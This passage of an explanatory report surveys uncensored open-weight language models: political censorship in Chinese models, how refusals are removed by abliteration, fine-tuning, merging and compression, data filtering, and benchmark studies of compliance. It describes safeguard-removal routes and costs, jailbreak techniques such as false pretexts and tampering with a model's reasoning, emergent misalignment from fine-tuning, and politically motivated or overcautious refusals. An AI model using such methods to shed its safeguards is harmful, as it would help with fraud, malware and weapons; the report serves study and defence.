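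Liu and colleagues isolated the political element more cleanly by writing lawful, non-violent requests, such as one for help organising a petition, and changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four current Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed a user in China towards official channels.

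Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, 22.9% of the time compared with 0%. Liu and colleagues do not establish why. Concern for the user's safety is one possible explanation, since organising a petition can be riskier in China than in Canada.

The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to help mobilise people in *support* of the government, but only 41.7% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research found that China's censorship of social media also targeted organised action more than criticism. This is good evidence that the refusals follow a political pattern and are not just general caution.

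Counting refusals misses much of the censorship, however. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with the official line. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has always belonged to China. The behaviour persisted when people ran R1 on their own machines, so DeepSeek had built it into the weights rather than relying on a filter.

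Open refusals are easy to recognise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 replies in which GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them were identical. Readers who get such a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may not realise that anything is missing from a fluent official answer.

### What R1-1776 changed and what it kept

To make R1-1776, Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then trained R1 further on factual answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where those answers came from.

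One of Perplexity's examples, reported by eWeek, was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 responded with a political statement, whereas R1 1776 discussed the financial risks. According to its model card, R1 1776 matched the original in mathematics and reasoning, and Perplexity checked its political answers on more than 1,000 examples.

Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776's answers to their 10,030 prompts, but they found mistakes. One answer described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated both statements false. The researchers also got full answers from the original R1, and GPT-4.1 preferred them to R1-1776's for accuracy 58% of the time. The original R1 apparently already contained a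 good deal of information about these subjects, and removing the censorship did not make the answers reliable.

Removing refusals may also leave a political slant that the model learned from its training text. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media can influence models through that text, even when the government does not regulate the developer. This could help explain why two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were friendlier to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English (Osmonbekov, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, 2026). *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that R1's censorship hides a neutral model.

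Compression can bring the refusals back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. An 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was running the compressed one for customers. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

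Quantization made R1-1776 censored again but barely changed Beam's refusals. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggests that Perplexity's training changed the weights so little that rounding them cancelled the change. If so, people who download a quantized copy of R1-1776 may get a more censored model than they expect.

The 8-bit copy also refused requests about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Perplexity had tried to remove only political refusals, so the full-precision model probably kept these refusals too. The test doesn't prove this, though, because the compressed copy had regained political refusals that the full-precision model lacked.

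### Tiananmen and weapons

People would call both R1-1776 and a model that gives instructions for making a weapon "uncensored". To separate the two cases, Naseh and colleagues call a refusal "global censorship" if models from other developers also refuse, and "local censorship" if only one model refuses and the refusal reflects the policy of its developer or government. By this test, refusing to discuss Tiananmen is local censorship, and refusing to explain how to build a bomb is global censorship.

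The distinction applies to individual requests rather than whole subjects. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that happened to be set in China. A model that answered all of them would be fulfilling harmful requests as well as avoiding Beijing's censorship.

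Agreement among developers is an imperfect guide because they can share the same mistake. The three models that Naseh and colleagues used to identify harmful prompts were all American, and one of them was Llama-3-8B, which had refused the user who was proud to be Jewish.

A more useful question is who an answer could harm. Refusing to describe the 1989 killings withholds documented history and mainly harms the person who asked. Working instructions for a weapon could help someone kill people who had no say in the matter. Hartford's arguments about culture and curiosity therefore make a strong case for restoring answers about Tiananmen but a weak one for restoring answers about weapons. The petition in Beijing is harder to classify because the person asking for the model's help is also the one it would put most at risk.

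## What is different inside an uncensored model, and what stays the same?

The original R1 contained more information about censored Chinese topics than its answers normally included. Similarly, models can refuse harmful requests even when they contain the relevant information. Removing these refusals changes how a model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

### Knowledge and disposition

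A model's knowledge is the information it can use to answer correctly, such as how a vaccine works. Its disposition is its tendency to respond to a request in a particular way, such as by answering, refusing or changing the subject. The weights store both, but models mostly acquire them at different stages. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the base stage, from trillions of fragments of text. Safety training comes later and is much shorter.

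*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) examines how fine-tuning affects a model's existing abilities. The study used artificial tasks with known rules, which make it easier to tell whether an ability is gone or only hidden. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them look altered, and abilities that seemed lost returned after a few steps of training on a related task.

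In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly argue that full-scale language models gain abilities almost indiscriminately during pretraining, and that later training only brings those abilities out in a usable form.

A safety-stripped copy therefore starts with the strengths and weaknesses of the original. If the original writes poor malicious code, the copy will also write it poorly, but without refusing. The wrapper idea also helps explain why safeguards are so easy to remove. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that in 2026, a team led by the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI altered all 21 leading open-weight models it tested so that they bypassed their safeguards.

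### Six routes to an uncensored model

Lin and colleagues read the model pages of the 11,598 uncensored models they identified and worked out how people made 11,368 of them. The table shows their count for each method alongside what that method changes.

| Route | Models | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Not counted separately | Nothing, because there were no trained refusals to remove |
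| Training on data without refusals | 1,620, including those trained on harmful data | Disposition |
| Training on harmful data | Included in the 1,620 | Disposition, plus added harmful content |
| Abliteration | 548 | Disposition |
| Merging | 744 | A blend of the parents' dispositions and knowledge |
| Copying an uncensored model in compressed form | 8,647 | File size, with some loss of accuracy |

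The counts add up to slightly more than 11,368, so some models must appear under more than one route.

**Data without refusals**, which Hartford used to train base models, can also make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse. Lin and colleagues found 161 datasets of this kind. Of the 562 trained models whose pages specify the method, 523 were made by adjusting only a small share of the weights, which takes much less computing power than adjusting them all.

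**Harmful data** also changes a model's disposition, but it can add material the original lacked, such as racist abuse or detailed erotic writing. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content. Language models wrote at least 55 of these, and people collected another 28 from websites such as Reddit and role-play forums.

Training a model on harmful data can have wider effects than its makers intend. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as cars. The model became broadly misaligned, meaning that it also behaved harmfully on unrelated subjects. Good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

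The researchers repeated the bad-advice experiment on "helpful-only" models, which lack trained refusals, and these became broadly misaligned too. A model can lack refusals without being malicious, but further training can make it malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore treats a lack of refusals and broad misalignment as distinct failures. A model that only refuses less will help with a scam if asked, while a broadly misaligned one may give dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question.

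It is unclear how many uncensored models have this problem. The bad advice in these experiments was mostly synthetic. When the researchers used human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. In at least one case, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

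**Abliteration** suppresses the model's internal representation of refusal. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and researchers have found a pattern in these numbers that accompanies refusals. With the pattern suppressed, the model can't represent refusal, so it tends to answer. Abliteration uses no new training text, so it doesn't teach the model anything about weapons or fraud.

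**Merging** usually produces a model that refuses at a rate between those of its parent models. However, the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge that refused less often than one of its parents.

Copies make up about three quarters of the total. All but three of the 8,647 compressed models are quantized copies, and the other three are copies with some of the network's connections or layers removed. People's computers differ in memory and software, so uploaders publish the same model in several sizes and formats, and each version can have its own page.

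Some uploaders do this on a large scale. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that one account hosted 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories he collected. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' count of 11,598 models would fall to about 2,950, including many merges of one another.

Lin and colleagues also compared a sample of models from each route with their parent models. Training raised average compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%, while merged and compressed models stayed within four percentage points of their parents. Those parents were mostly uncensored already, so merging and compressing them spread compliance that someone else had introduced.

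### What a model loses

Altering the weights could damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Sokhansanj found that 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and another 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words. The unmodified models produced no errors.

He concludes that removing safeguards does not have to reduce capability. His test offers only limited support for this, because it measured replies to unsafe prompts and not how well the models did ordinary work. The comparison may also exaggerate how much the modifications damaged the models. The unmodified models refused most of the prompts, and a short refusal is unlikely to contain nonsense. Some of the modified models were also compressed, which could have caused part of the damage.

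*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The researchers suppressed the representation of refusal in six models and asked each one 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law and history. As a control, they also suppressed a random pattern in each model.

| Model | Score before alteration | Change with refusal suppressed (percentage points) | Change with random pattern suppressed (percentage points) |
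|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four of the six models scored slightly higher without refusals, and the largest drop was 2.1 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, differences this small may be due to chance.

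Multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model can recognise a fact, so they could miss damage to longer reasoning. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that abliteration mostly had little effect on general test scores, but that one model lost about 19 percentage points on school mathematics problems. An uncensored model is therefore usually about as capable as its original, but a careless alteration can seriously damage it, and the model's page may not mention the damage.

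### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a safety-stripped copy can use it, whereas filtering the training data aims to keep it out.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built the 6.9-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier, which withstood 10,000 steps of retraining. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about hazardous biology removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier rechecked some of them. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

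The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when they judged each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options. Retraining them on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. The same retraining quickly undid another safeguard, which the researchers had added after base training to disrupt the model's processing of hazardous topics.

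Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual words and phrases from the training data with removing whole documents. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

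A model that knows little about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the one trained without medical terms refused them about twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, without refusing many more ordinary requests. It probably only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

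### How long filtering lasts

The effects of filtering generally last longer than safeguards added later, but estimates of how long vary widely. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model of about one billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 fragments of medical text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on about 300 million fragments.

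The two tests measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical articles, and a model can improve at that by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts.

Glarou and Jaggi then went beyond filtering by making the model deliberately worse at predicting medical text every 50 steps during base training. The model then needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up, and its general ability suffered little. But two million fragments is still a small amount of text for anyone able to retrain a model.

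Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are more pessimistic about filtering. They studied models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

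By one estimate, reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Removing refusals costs a similar amount. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model ten times larger for under $200.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how hard the missing material is to get. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be an attacker's main obstacle. They took their hazardous biology text from a collection covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and they think gathering good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Viral protein sequences are much easier to get because scientists share them in public databases. Filtering is likely to protect best where the dangerous text is rare and takes expertise to write.

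An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can give it a relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions based on scientific abstracts, then gave the tested models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding the safeguard that disrupts processing of hazardous topics stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and the open-book format. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it themselves, so the model's help may add little in such cases.

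Filtering training data does little to change a model's disposition, and it can backfire. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge, whereas hazardous biology depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents.

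Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive and defensive cybersecurity. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw needs to understand how someone could exploit it, so removing material about hacking would also make the model worse at protecting software.

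## How differently do censored and uncensored models behave when tested?

Removing refusals leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so tests of uncensored models mainly measure how often they answer harmful requests. Two 2025 studies compared groups of censored and uncensored models this way and found wide gaps. In Sokhansanj's test, altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe prompts on average, and unaltered ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues reported 69.29% for uncensored models and 23.12% for censored ones. The measured gap depends on the choice of models and prompts, and on what counts as an answer.

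### How the two tests worked

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj picked 20 altered models from the thousands he had found, along with five unaltered ones for comparison. His selection script favoured large and recent models and was designed to cover the main model families. He had DeepSeek's R1 draft the prompts, then edited them by hand. He avoided well-known public test sets because people who remove refusals may have used those prompts in training. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests, and three included a simple jailbreak.

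GPT-5 then judged the replies. It counted partial compliance as compliance, but not "diversions", in which a model answers a safer version of the request. The paper reports 50 prompts, though its appendix lists 49. Either way, the average altered model complied with about 40 prompts and the average unaltered model with nine or ten.

The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported a lower figure for the altered models, 74.1%, and put the unaltered ones at 18.8%. It tested the same 20 models but used a weaker judge, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Sokhansanj later checked 300 replies and found that this judge matched his own labels of whether a model had complied only 89.0% of the time. GPT-5 matched his labels 99.7% of the time. The change of judge is the most likely reason for the six-point difference, so 80.0% is the better figure.

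DeepSeek's version of Qwen, a weakly safeguarded model in the unaltered group, had a 39% compliance rate, far above the rest. Because there are only five models in that group, leaving this one out would noticeably lower the baseline, from an average of 19% to about 14%.

Compliance rates within each group, censored and uncensored, had a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points, a measure of how far individual models typically were from their group's average. The 61-point gap between the two groups is far too large to be an accident of which models Sokhansanj picked. But two particular models could easily differ by five points by chance, especially since he ran the models at a setting that makes their replies vary from one attempt to the next.

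Lin and colleagues tested more models, 84 uncensored and 22 censored. To get these, they took 48 from the thousands that their program had labelled uncensored, 12 for each of four ways of making them, and added the models these came from. Each model received 55 prompts, five from each of 11 categories in CatQA, a public set of harmful questions based on the usage rules of companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

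In a test that used a list of 227 phrases to identify refusals, the average uncensored model answered about 38 of 55 prompts and the average censored model about 13. Two other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, then rated the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The uncensored models averaged 4.24 from GPT-4o and 4.18 from Llama, while the censored models averaged 1.94 and 1.76.

The four methods have equal weight in the sample, although compressed copies make up about three quarters of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found. Weighting each method's average by how common the method is also gives about 69%.

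Behavior varied within both groups of models. Uncensored models refused about 17 of the 55 prompts on average, but some refused far fewer, including one trained on a dataset of toxic material, which answered 51. In Sokhansanj's test, the most compliant model complied with nearly every request.

Size had little to do with how compliant the models were. One of Sokhansanj's 14-billion-parameter models ranked sixth of the 20, ahead of many larger ones, and a heavily compressed copy ranked second. The original model's refusal rate also did not reliably predict how often altered versions would refuse. The unaltered Qwen models refused even more often than Llama did, yet altered versions of Qwen ranked near the top for compliance. Altered versions of Llama were among the least compliant, which might suggest that Meta's safety training is hard to remove, though Llama's original refusal rate would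 not explain why.

### Which requests uncensored models still refuse

The results behind the averages vary widely by subject. The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for all 11 categories. The last column is the average harmfulness score that GPT-4o gave the uncensored models.

| Category | Uncensored models answered | Censored models answered | Harmfulness, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% | 4.64 |
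| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% | 4.61 |
| Economic harm | 80% | 21% | 4.56 |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% | 4.47 |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 24% | 4.44 |
| Privacy violations | 76% | 32% | 4.44 |
| Physical harm | 68% | 22% | 3.77 |
| Child abuse | 66% | 21% | 3.83 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% | 4.47 |
| Tailored financial advice | 53% | 23% | 3.56 |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% | 3.79 |

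Uncensored models answered more often in every category, but the gap was 59 points for malware and only 25 for adult content. The small gap for adult content is odd, because people make many uncensored models specifically for erotic writing. The way Lin and colleagues counted refusals may partly explain it.

Two of the categories, political campaigning and financial advice, are included because AI companies restrict them, though both activities are legal in most places. Giving a share tip therefore raises a model's score as much as writing a computer virus, which is a reason to look at the category scores as well as the total.

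Sokhansanj's prompts have a similar problem. Of the 49 in his appendix, 23 relate to Chinese regulations, 14 to European ones and 12 to neither. The Chinese group mixes political requests with plainly harmful ones. According to the preprint, removing refusals raised compliance by 20 points on the prompts about social stability and by 80 points on those about commercial fraud in China. The first increase was smaller because unaltered models already answered a fair number of the social stability prompts.

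For plainly criminal requests, the gap is wider than the overall averages suggest. On prompts that Sokhansanj classed as harmful instructions, which include requests for phishing scripts, compliance rose from effectively 0% to more than 75% after alteration. Developers had trained their models very thoroughly to refuse these requests, but the alterations undid that training.

Prompts about bias and stereotypes showed the smallest rise. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals aren't especially interested in making models bigoted, and that their training data concentrates on other subjects. Lin and colleagues' figure for hate, insults and violence seems to support this, since at 53% it was one of their lowest. But GPT-4o rated the replies in that category 4.47 for harmfulness, above the overall average, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about how restrained the models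 were.

Developers can deliberately train a model to be bigoted. Lin and colleagues also tested a small application trained on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hatred, while two censored models refused more than 90% of them.

Sokhansanj also compared altered models by the country their originals came from. Altered DeepSeek models complied with 50% of the general prompts, 74% of the Chinese ones and 80% of the European ones. He takes this as a sign of uneven safety training. The evidence is thin, since only two of the 20 models came from DeepSeek and there were only 12 general prompts. In the preprint, which used a weaker judge, the European figure was 90%.

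The altered versions of Western models complied more with the Chinese prompts than with the European ones. This is plausible, because Western developers have little reason to train a model to refuse questions about Chinese labour disputes.

### Models compared with their own originals

Sokhansanj's 80% and 19% come from two groups of models, not from the same models before and after someone altered them. Only about three of his five unaltered models have an altered copy among the 20. If the people who remove refusals tend to choose models that were already lenient, comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of removing refusals.

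Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing altered models with their parent models. The table gives the full comparison, with compliance converted to the number of prompts answered out of 55.

| Method | Original answered | Altered copy answered | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 11 (21%) | 43 (78%) | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Abliteration | 7 (13%) | 37 (68%) | 1.52 | 4.32 |
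| Merging | 34 (62%) | 36 (66%) | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Compression | 40 (72%) | 37 (68%) | 4.47 | 4.39 |

Training raised compliance by 57 points and abliteration by 56, so there is no sign here that either method removes more refusals. The trained copies ended up more compliant than the abliterated ones, but the models that people abliterated were stricter to begin with. With only 12 models for each method, the test could not detect a small difference.

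The four-point drop after compression amounts to about two prompts. It could be chance, or compression could have damaged a few replies.

These comparisons are the best evidence that deliberate alteration causes the gap. Several of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test had undergone both abliteration and further training, which suggests that some makers go further by combining methods.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

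Searching replies for a list of refusal phrases takes little time or compute, and anyone can repeat the count. However, any reply without those phrases counts as compliance, even if it is evasive or useless. For example, the model might change the subject, ask a question back or write three paragraphs of vague generalities.

Lin and colleagues' phrase list may miss refusals more often in uncensored models than in censored ones. They took its 227 phrases from scripts that people use to delete refusals from training data. Data cleaned this way contains few examples of those exact phrases, so a model trained on it that still declines a request may do so in words that aren't on the list.

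The list also counts some answers as refusals, as Lin and colleagues' figures show. The uncensored models' replies had an average harmfulness score of 4.24, and 69.29% of them were counted as answers. Even if all of those answers received the maximum score of 5, they would contribute only about 3.46 points to the average. The replies counted as refusals would therefore have to average at least 2.5, but a real refusal should score 1.

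Some of the supposed refusals must therefore have contained material that GPT-4o classified as harmful. Most likely, a model wrote what the user wanted but added a warning or moral remark containing one of the listed phrases, such as "harmful to human beings".

For adult content, the same calculation gives the supposed refusals an average of at least 3.0. The true compliance rate in that category is probably well above 40%, which would make the result less surprising. The same applies to hate, insults and violence, so the two studies may agree less about bigotry than they appear to.

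Using an AI judge avoids the problem of fixed phrases, but the choice of judge matters a lot. Sokhansanj compared five judges' labels with his own for 300 replies. The first column of figures shows how often each judge chose the same category as he did, and the second shows how often it agreed with him on whether the model had complied.

| Judge | Same category | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
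| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Llama 3.3, the worst judge in this comparison, is also one of the two judges that Lin and colleagues used to rate harmfulness. Their task was different, and Llama 3.3's average scores were close to GPT-4o's. But two judges can have similar averages and still disagree about many individual replies, so this is only mildly reassuring.

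Sokhansanj wrote the judges' instructions and labelled all 300 replies himself, so GPT-5's near-perfect agreement with him shows only that it applies his categories the way he does. A second person might have drawn the lines elsewhere, and the line between a refusal and partial compliance matters most. His definitions count a few vague sentences about making a dangerous substance as partial compliance, even if they give no real guidance. Some of the replies in the altered models' 80% would therefore not help anyone.

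Neither study checked whether the answers were correct. A judge can rate a set of instructions as extremely harmful because it looks detailed and confident, even if following it would achieve nothing. This matters especially for malware, because nobody ran the code and it was the category where uncensored models scored highest on both of Lin and colleagues' measures with GPT-4o as the judge. The studies also didn't compare the models' answers with what a person could find through an ordinary web search. The tests measure willingness to help, but assessing danger also requires knowing how accurate the help is and how much it adds.

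The samples are also limited. Sokhansanj tested no models smaller than about 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in his collection is about 8 billion, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Lin and colleagues used only five prompts per category, so one unusually mild or ambiguous prompt could shift a category's result by many points. Their prompts also came from a public set that some makers of uncensored models may have used for training.

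These weaknesses affect the two studies differently. One used fixed phrases to classify responses, the other used an AI judge, and their prompts came from different sources. Both still found that uncensored models answered most harmful requests and censored models refused most of them. It is therefore well established that the two kinds of model differ greatly in how they respond to openly harmful requests, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

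### Requests that do not sound harmful

Most prompts in both studies made their harmful purpose obvious, but real requests often don't. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, which shows how much this difference can matter.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more complicated result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own servers, so no Z.ai filter could affect the replies. They then tested the model's response to hacking requests in two ways.

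CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single requests for help with activities such as sabotage and evading security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking techniques also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make its replies less detailed.

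The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model gets a vulnerable version of the program that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix, and can use software tools for up to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 never refused any of the tasks.

CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when a request isn't framed as openly malicious. That fits the earlier explanation for SaferAI's result. But the two CAISI tests differ in format as well as framing. One uses single questions and the other uses long sessions with tools, where safety training that works in conversation may carry over poorly. A cleaner experiment would test a model on the same task with and without a stated purpose.

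It's also debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused the ten tasks. Security researchers build working attacks to show that a flaw is serious, and a model that always declined would be of little use to them. A model that never refuses may still fail at the task. On the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the steps that count toward the benchmark score.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. Part of the difference from the American models arose because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, whereas GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. CAISI measured compliance and detail, partly by counting relevant keywords, but did not assess accuracy.

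GLM-5.2 would probably look censored in a test like Sokhansanj's, where most requests are blunt, and uncensored in one like SaferAI's. Whether it complies seems to depend mainly on whether the user reveals a bad purpose. A single compliance rate therefore isn't enough to classify a model as censored or uncensored, because it measures only how the model responds to a particular kind of request.

How much difference uncensoring makes depends on the request. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, so a copy with its refusals removed could not have refused fewer. Removing refusals would matter more for the 30 openly malicious requests, but a competent attacker does not need to state a motive. CAISI tested no altered copies, and it treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because people can remove the refusals from downloaded weights.

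Other requests are harder to disguise. Someone who wants racist propaganda has to ask for recognisably racist text, whatever reason they give. A censored model can refuse such a request based on the text itself, so the choice between a censored and an uncensored model probably matters more here than for technical work with legitimate uses.

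## How do uncensored models differ from closed models and from jailbroken ones?

GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks even though nobody had altered it, so a censored open-weight model can be as permissive as an uncensored one. Closed models differ from both because their developers keep control of them after release. The table assumes that people run the open-weight models themselves.

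| | Closed model | Censored open-weight model | Uncensored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the safeguards? | The developer | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, though few refusals remain |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer patch a flaw? | Yes, for all users at once | Only in a new release, which leaves old copies as they were | Only in a new release, which leaves old copies as they were |
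| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No | No |
| What does it cost to run? | The provider's price | Hardware and electricity, or rented computers | The same as the original model |

The two open-weight columns are nearly identical. Removing a model's refusals changes how it behaves, but its developer had already given up control by publishing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose this control permanently. It also lists benefits that follow from the same loss of control. Users can keep their data private, and no provider can change or retire a model they depend on.

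Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack on a company network, in which a model processes 100 million word fragments. At the developers' advertised prices, the attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for using a model over the internet, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of running one privately.

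That cost depends mostly on the model's size. A good home computer can run a small quantized model, but *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) points out that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Removing the refusals does not shrink a model, so an uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 needs the same hardware.

### Jailbreaks and altered copies

A jailbreak is a prompt, whereas an altered copy of a model is a file. When someone jailbreaks a closed model, the prompt reaches the provider's computers, where staff or an automated system may notice it. The provider can then adjust a filter, train the model further or close the account. The user's next request goes to the updated system, where the old prompt may no longer work. Providers also ask outsiders for help. For example, Anthropic has a programme for security researchers to report possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

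An altered copy needs no special prompt, because the refusals are gone from the weights. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, jailbreaks take expertise to write and providers may patch them, while uncensored models lack restrictions by design and people can share them freely. Even if Z.ai released a much stricter model, existing altered copies of GLM-5.3 would still work.

However, a jailbreak is temporary only if someone can patch the model. One that works on a downloaded model will keep working as long as the user keeps that copy. Even the provider of a closed model has to notice a jailbreak before responding, and a reworded prompt may still work after the original is blocked.

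Anthropic's September 2026 study of GLM-5.3 shows how much depends on access to the weights. According to Vonk's account, the success rates of 64% to 100% that Fasano and colleagues reported come from three techniques, each tried 50 times:

| Technique | GLM-5.3 complied | Could an ordinary user try it on Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a false reason for the request | 64% | Yes, but it failed |
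| Tampering with the model's reasoning before it answers | 92% | No, Anthropic's interface does not allow it |
| Altering the weights | 100% | No, the weights are not public |

Tampering with a model's reasoning is a jailbreak because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic can prevent this by not offering a feature that allows it, but Z.ai cannot when people run its model on their own computers. A model's resistance to jailbreak prompts is therefore a poor guide to how safe its published weights are. CAISI drew the same conclusion about GLM-5.2.

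The 100% figure applies only to the simulated scenario. The altered model still refused 2% to 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before it was altered. Its score on science questions did not fall.

### Closed models with fewer safeguards

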